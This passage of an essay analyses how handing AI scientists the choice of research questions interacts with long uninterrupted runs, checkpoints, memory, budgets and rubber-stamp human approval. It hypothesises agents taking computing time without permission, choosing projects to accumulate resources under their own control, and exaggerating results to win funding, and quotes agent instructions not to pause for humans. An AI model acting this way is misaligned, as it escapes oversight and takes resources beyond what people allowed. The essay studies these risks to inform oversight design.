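
These results may not last, because the models were probably not trained to choose questions. Nachkov and colleagues think their model had likely never been trained to come up with tasks, and they plan to train it to do so using rewards. There has been little demand for the skill so far. Kanke cites an assessment by METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

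A trained system's choice of question depends on what its training rewards. Suppose it can choose between an easy question, with a 90% chance of an acceptable paper worth 1 point to science, and a hard one, with a 10% chance of an acceptable paper worth 50 points. Rewarding acceptable papers favors the easy question, with an expected reward of 0.9 against 0.1, while rewarding scientific value favors the hard one, with 5 against 0.9. Acceptable papers are much easier to count than scientific value is to measure, so training could turn the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easiest to study, from a weakness into a firm preference.

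That preference would be harder to change by rewriting a sentence. If a laboratory told the system to work on drinking water, the system would probably comply, but it might look for whichever question on the topic was easiest to publish.

Rewarding a system only after a year of projects would also give it a reason to gather resources for later projects. Foster and colleagues' component isn't trained this way, but in their preliminary tests the right answer was already the candidate whose later versions scored best, even if it did worse at first. Developers who want better choices will probably reward this kind of foresight.

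Some of the findings should therefore carry over better than others. With training, systems could learn to remember finished tasks and explore without being prompted. Their tendency to choose questions that use the same few public datasets should last longer, since any system that has to check its answers against open data will have the same short list to choose from.

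## Whether execution stays the same when the next question is handed over

For a single project, a laboratory can give the system the same tools, hours and money whoever chooses the question. Keeping execution the same is much harder for a series of projects, because a person who sets the next question also gets a chance to stop the work.

### Fifty projects of 12 hours

Suppose an AI scientist has to do 50 projects analysing films of bacteria, and each takes 12 hours. If people set every question, the system stops after each project and waits for the next question. Each question is then also a checkpoint, so there are 50 checkpoints and no run lasts longer than 12 hours. If the system picks each next question itself and continues, the only checkpoint is at the start and the run lasts 600 hours, or 25 days.

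When the laboratory hands over the choice of questions, it also makes the longest run 50 times longer, perhaps without realizing it. Suppose the system starts counting dead cells as survivors at a random moment, and a person would notice at the next checkpoint or at the end of the run. The mistake would last six hours on average with 50 checkpoints and 300 hours with one, during which dozens of later projects may build on it.

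If the second system also takes computing time from another team, 25 days without interruption could explain that just as well as its freedom to choose questions.

### Separating the choice from the length

Two variants can separate these effects. In the first, people write a list of questions in advance, and the next one is drawn at random whenever the AI finishes a project. The run still lasts 600 hours, but the AI doesn't choose any of the questions. In the second, the AI proposes every question and a person approves each one before the work starts, so the AI still chooses the questions and all the checkpoints remain.

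The last column of this table contains invented results, to show how the comparison would work:

| Arrangement | Checkpoints | Longest run | Computing hours taken without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set each question | 50 | 12 hours | 2 |
| Dice pick from people's list | 1 | 600 hours | 8 |
| AI proposes, a person approves | 50 | 12 hours | 3 |
| AI picks and continues | 1 | 600 hours | 15 |

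Choosing questions accounts for only part of the 13-hour difference between the first and last rows. The dice run adds 6 hours even though the AI chooses nothing in it, and the approval variant adds only 1. The other 6 appear only when the AI both selects the questions and works without interruption.

If the dice run turned out as badly as the last row, the extra agency would come from long execution, and stopping the AI from choosing its questions wouldn't help. If the approval variant turned out as badly, the extra agency would come from the AI's choice of questions. If neither did, the laboratory could remove much of the problem by either keeping the checkpoints or choosing the questions itself.

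The definitions of agency also treat the two variants differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy largely by how much supervision a system needs, so a system that can handle the dice run should score well. The dice run adds nothing to a system's agency under Luck and colleagues' definition, because the system generates none of its own research questions. The approval variant could increase agency under that definition if the system proposes questions by its own standard.

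Neither variant is a perfect control. A good result in the approval variant might mean that selection adds little, or that the person rejected the troublesome proposals, so the laboratory would have to examine the rejected ones too. In the dice variant, the next question is chosen without regard to what the system has just found out.

Existing systems already separate the two changes to some extent. Fujimura's system chose its own questions, but Fujimura ended each run after one paper. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did roughly the opposite with autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script, tests the result, and keeps or discards the change. According to Fortune (2026), the agent can modify only one file, to improve one metric, and each experiment has a fixed time limit. A person has therefore set the question, but the instructions quoted by the software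 vendor Verdent include "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". Fortune reports that the instructions also specify when to stop looping, which is hard to reconcile with the "NEVER STOP" that Verdent quotes. Laboratories can therefore remove checkpoints without letting the system choose its questions.

### Why a finished experiment doesn't supply the next question

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on how people and AI agents developed a language model together, argues that even a successful experiment doesn't show whether to refine the approach, revisit an assumption or go in a different direction. This is a reason to doubt the objection that choosing the next question is just part of carrying on, since each result leads to the next experiment.

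Suppose slow growth turns out to explain 60% of the surviving bacteria. The system could look for a second cause that explains the rest, check whether its measure of growth is too crude, ask why the slow cells were slow, or leave the subject because 60% is enough for the hospital. The result is compatible with all four, so the choice depends on chance in the dice run and on the system's selection criterion in the self-directed run.

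A fairer control than dice would be a fixed rule that uses results, such as "Study whichever group of cells the last result explained worst". The system would then follow up its findings for 600 hours without choosing what to follow up. If it still behaved differently from a system that chose freely, the ability to respond to results couldn't explain the difference.

The development of Atria Dawn also gives some evidence about who makes such choices in practice. Its developers analysed 769 task records from 56 participants. AI proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods or parameters, but in only 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope. People made the final choice in 93.4% of the decisions about goals or scope. Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already set.

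Meanwhile, the agents did more between one human prompt and the next. For 22 participants, the median went from 11.0 actions to 28.5 within four weeks. Many researchers also turned off permission requests so that long runs wouldn't stall, which *Atria Dawn* attributes to convenience rather than a deliberate decision about authority. The agents therefore worked with fewer interruptions, while people still made nearly all the choices about goals.

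### Choosing a question for the sake of later ones

A system with an assigned question may already have a reason to get more computing power, as in the example with 12 goals, but it can't choose its question for that reason. A system that selects a series of questions can choose one because the answer will bring it better tools, money or computing power for the next.

How attractive this is depends on how long the series lasts. Suppose an ordinary project is worth 10 points. A tool project is worth nothing in itself, but makes every later project 5% more valuable, and these gains compound. If the system does *n* tool projects first and spends the rest of its 50 projects on ordinary questions, the total value is

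$$10\,(50-n)\times 1.05^{\,n}$$

With no tool projects, the total is 500 points. The maximum is about 864, which the system reaches by spending 29 projects on tools and 21 on bacteria. If the series has only 20 projects, a single tool project leaves 19 bacteria projects worth 10.5 points each. That makes 199.5 points, compared with 200 without tools, so the system has no reason to work on tools.

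Real tools don't keep getting 5% better with every project, so 29 is probably far too many. The effect of the series' length is more realistic. The same system with the same criterion can have a strong reason to build up resources in a long series and none in a short one. This is one way selection and long execution could together produce something that neither produces alone, like the 6 extra hours in the table.

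Human scientists plan like this too. *Project2Task* (2026), which describes a planner for research agents, gives the example of a doctoral project on reliable AI agents. Work on memory comes first because the later work on planning and checking results builds on it. Nobody would object to this. It matters more who can use what the early projects produce. Better software for tracking cells helps everybody in the laboratory, whereas computing credit in an account that only the system controls mostly helps the system.

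The dice rule out this kind of planning. The approval variant allows it, but a person could notice it if they look at the whole series. If they read only one proposal every 12 hours, each of 29 proposals for a better tool could seem reasonable.

Some research systems already have parts of what such planning needs. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), a coordinating agent reads a memory of earlier findings and decides whether to explore a new direction or to revisit, challenge or combine old ones. Other agents then carry out the plan without changing what is to be tested. *AutoSci* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its memory across complete projects and uses feedback and experimental results to revise its own skills and procedures, so one project can improve the tools for the next. But this improvement is a by-product of whatever the system was studying,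 and a system can improve this way without ever choosing a question in order to improve.

### Memory between projects

What the system remembers may also change when people stop setting the questions. A laboratory that assigns each question might start a new session every time, while a system that continues by itself keeps its notes, code and conclusions.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of memory while people set every task. They gave five AI agents series of three to five machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. In one version the agent kept its session and files from one task to the next, and in the other it started each task afresh.

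All five agents found good solutions sooner with memory. A quarter of the way through the time allowed for a task, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a substantially better final result with memory. Memory sometimes made results worse, for example when an agent applied an old lesson where it no longer held. Qin and colleagues warn that one wrong assumption left in the files could affect several later tasks.

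So execution can change during a series even if the system chooses nothing. A fair comparison would give all four arrangements in the table the same memory. This is possible because a person can approve the next project without deleting the notes from the last one. But these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show what an agent would retain over 600 hours of work.

People also carry knowledge from one project to the next. *Atria Dawn* reports that what an agent learned from a failed run stayed in that session or its records, while the researcher took the lesson into the next run. Of the 588 difficulties participants recalled, 76.0% were resolved with human help, mostly when someone explained the context, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. Removing people from the gaps between projects could therefore make execution both longer and worse. A system might look less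 like an agent in the 600-hour run simply because it got stuck on the second day.

### Renewed budgets

A budget can replace some of the lost checkpoints, but only if it runs out. Suppose the laboratory pays for 20 projects and then decides whether to pay for more. That decision is a new checkpoint. If the system plans only as far as its current budget, the tool projects in the example also stop being worthwhile. If the money renews automatically, there is no new checkpoint and the tool projects remain worthwhile.

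If renewal depends on results, a system with assigned questions can improve its chances only through how it answers them, for example by working harder or by exaggerating. A system that chooses its questions can also pick ones likely to impress whoever controls the money, as researchers who depend on grants are tempted to do.

Kanke's study can't show whether current agents would give in to this temptation, because every experiment they proposed ran with the same limits, however they ranked it. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments and letting it revise the division after the first results. Researchers could test for the temptation directly by adding a second budget that depends on those results and comparing the agent's choices with those it makes when it knows no more money is coming.

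### When approval becomes routine

The approval variant nominally keeps 50 checkpoints, but they do little if the person always agrees. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured how easily this happens. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Each of several decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip that the participants didn't know about determined which one the agent would favour.

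On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same rate would result if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and had no influence on the rest. Most participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

If approving research questions worked the same way, a person would independently judge only about 14 of the 50 proposals. Spread evenly, those would come about 43 hours apart instead of 12. This is a rough guide, since the participants were choosing between two reasonable methods, not deciding what to study, and they may have resisted more on the bigger decision. The coin flip for the final recommendation shifted it by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069), although the agent's earlier preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations.

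Even a person who approves everything without reading it has some effect. The system stops when that person is ill or on holiday, and anyone who gets worried can refuse the next request. But the laboratory can't count on such a person to notice that the last ten projects all aimed to get more computers. *Atria Dawn* warns that people may eventually become "reviewers who can only say 'yes'", because what they can ask for is limited by what they know.

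### What the leading laboratories have handed over

The leading AI companies seem to have extended how long agents spend carrying out research tasks much more than they have let agents choose the questions. As Kanke notes, METR's assessment of four of these companies for February and March 2026 found no evidence that they relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Agents may still have influenced those decisions, for instance by drafting the options.

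The later evidence comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of human labour, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what they wrote. That fraction may understate the agents' influence, since a question can take one sentence to propose and thousands of lines of code to answer.

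Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves. At that level, most of the agents' everyday work still falls short of completing a series of 50 projects without human help, whoever chooses the questions. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that it should work under human supervision. Whether the supervisors make a real decision after each project, before the next one starts, will matter as much as who writes the questions.
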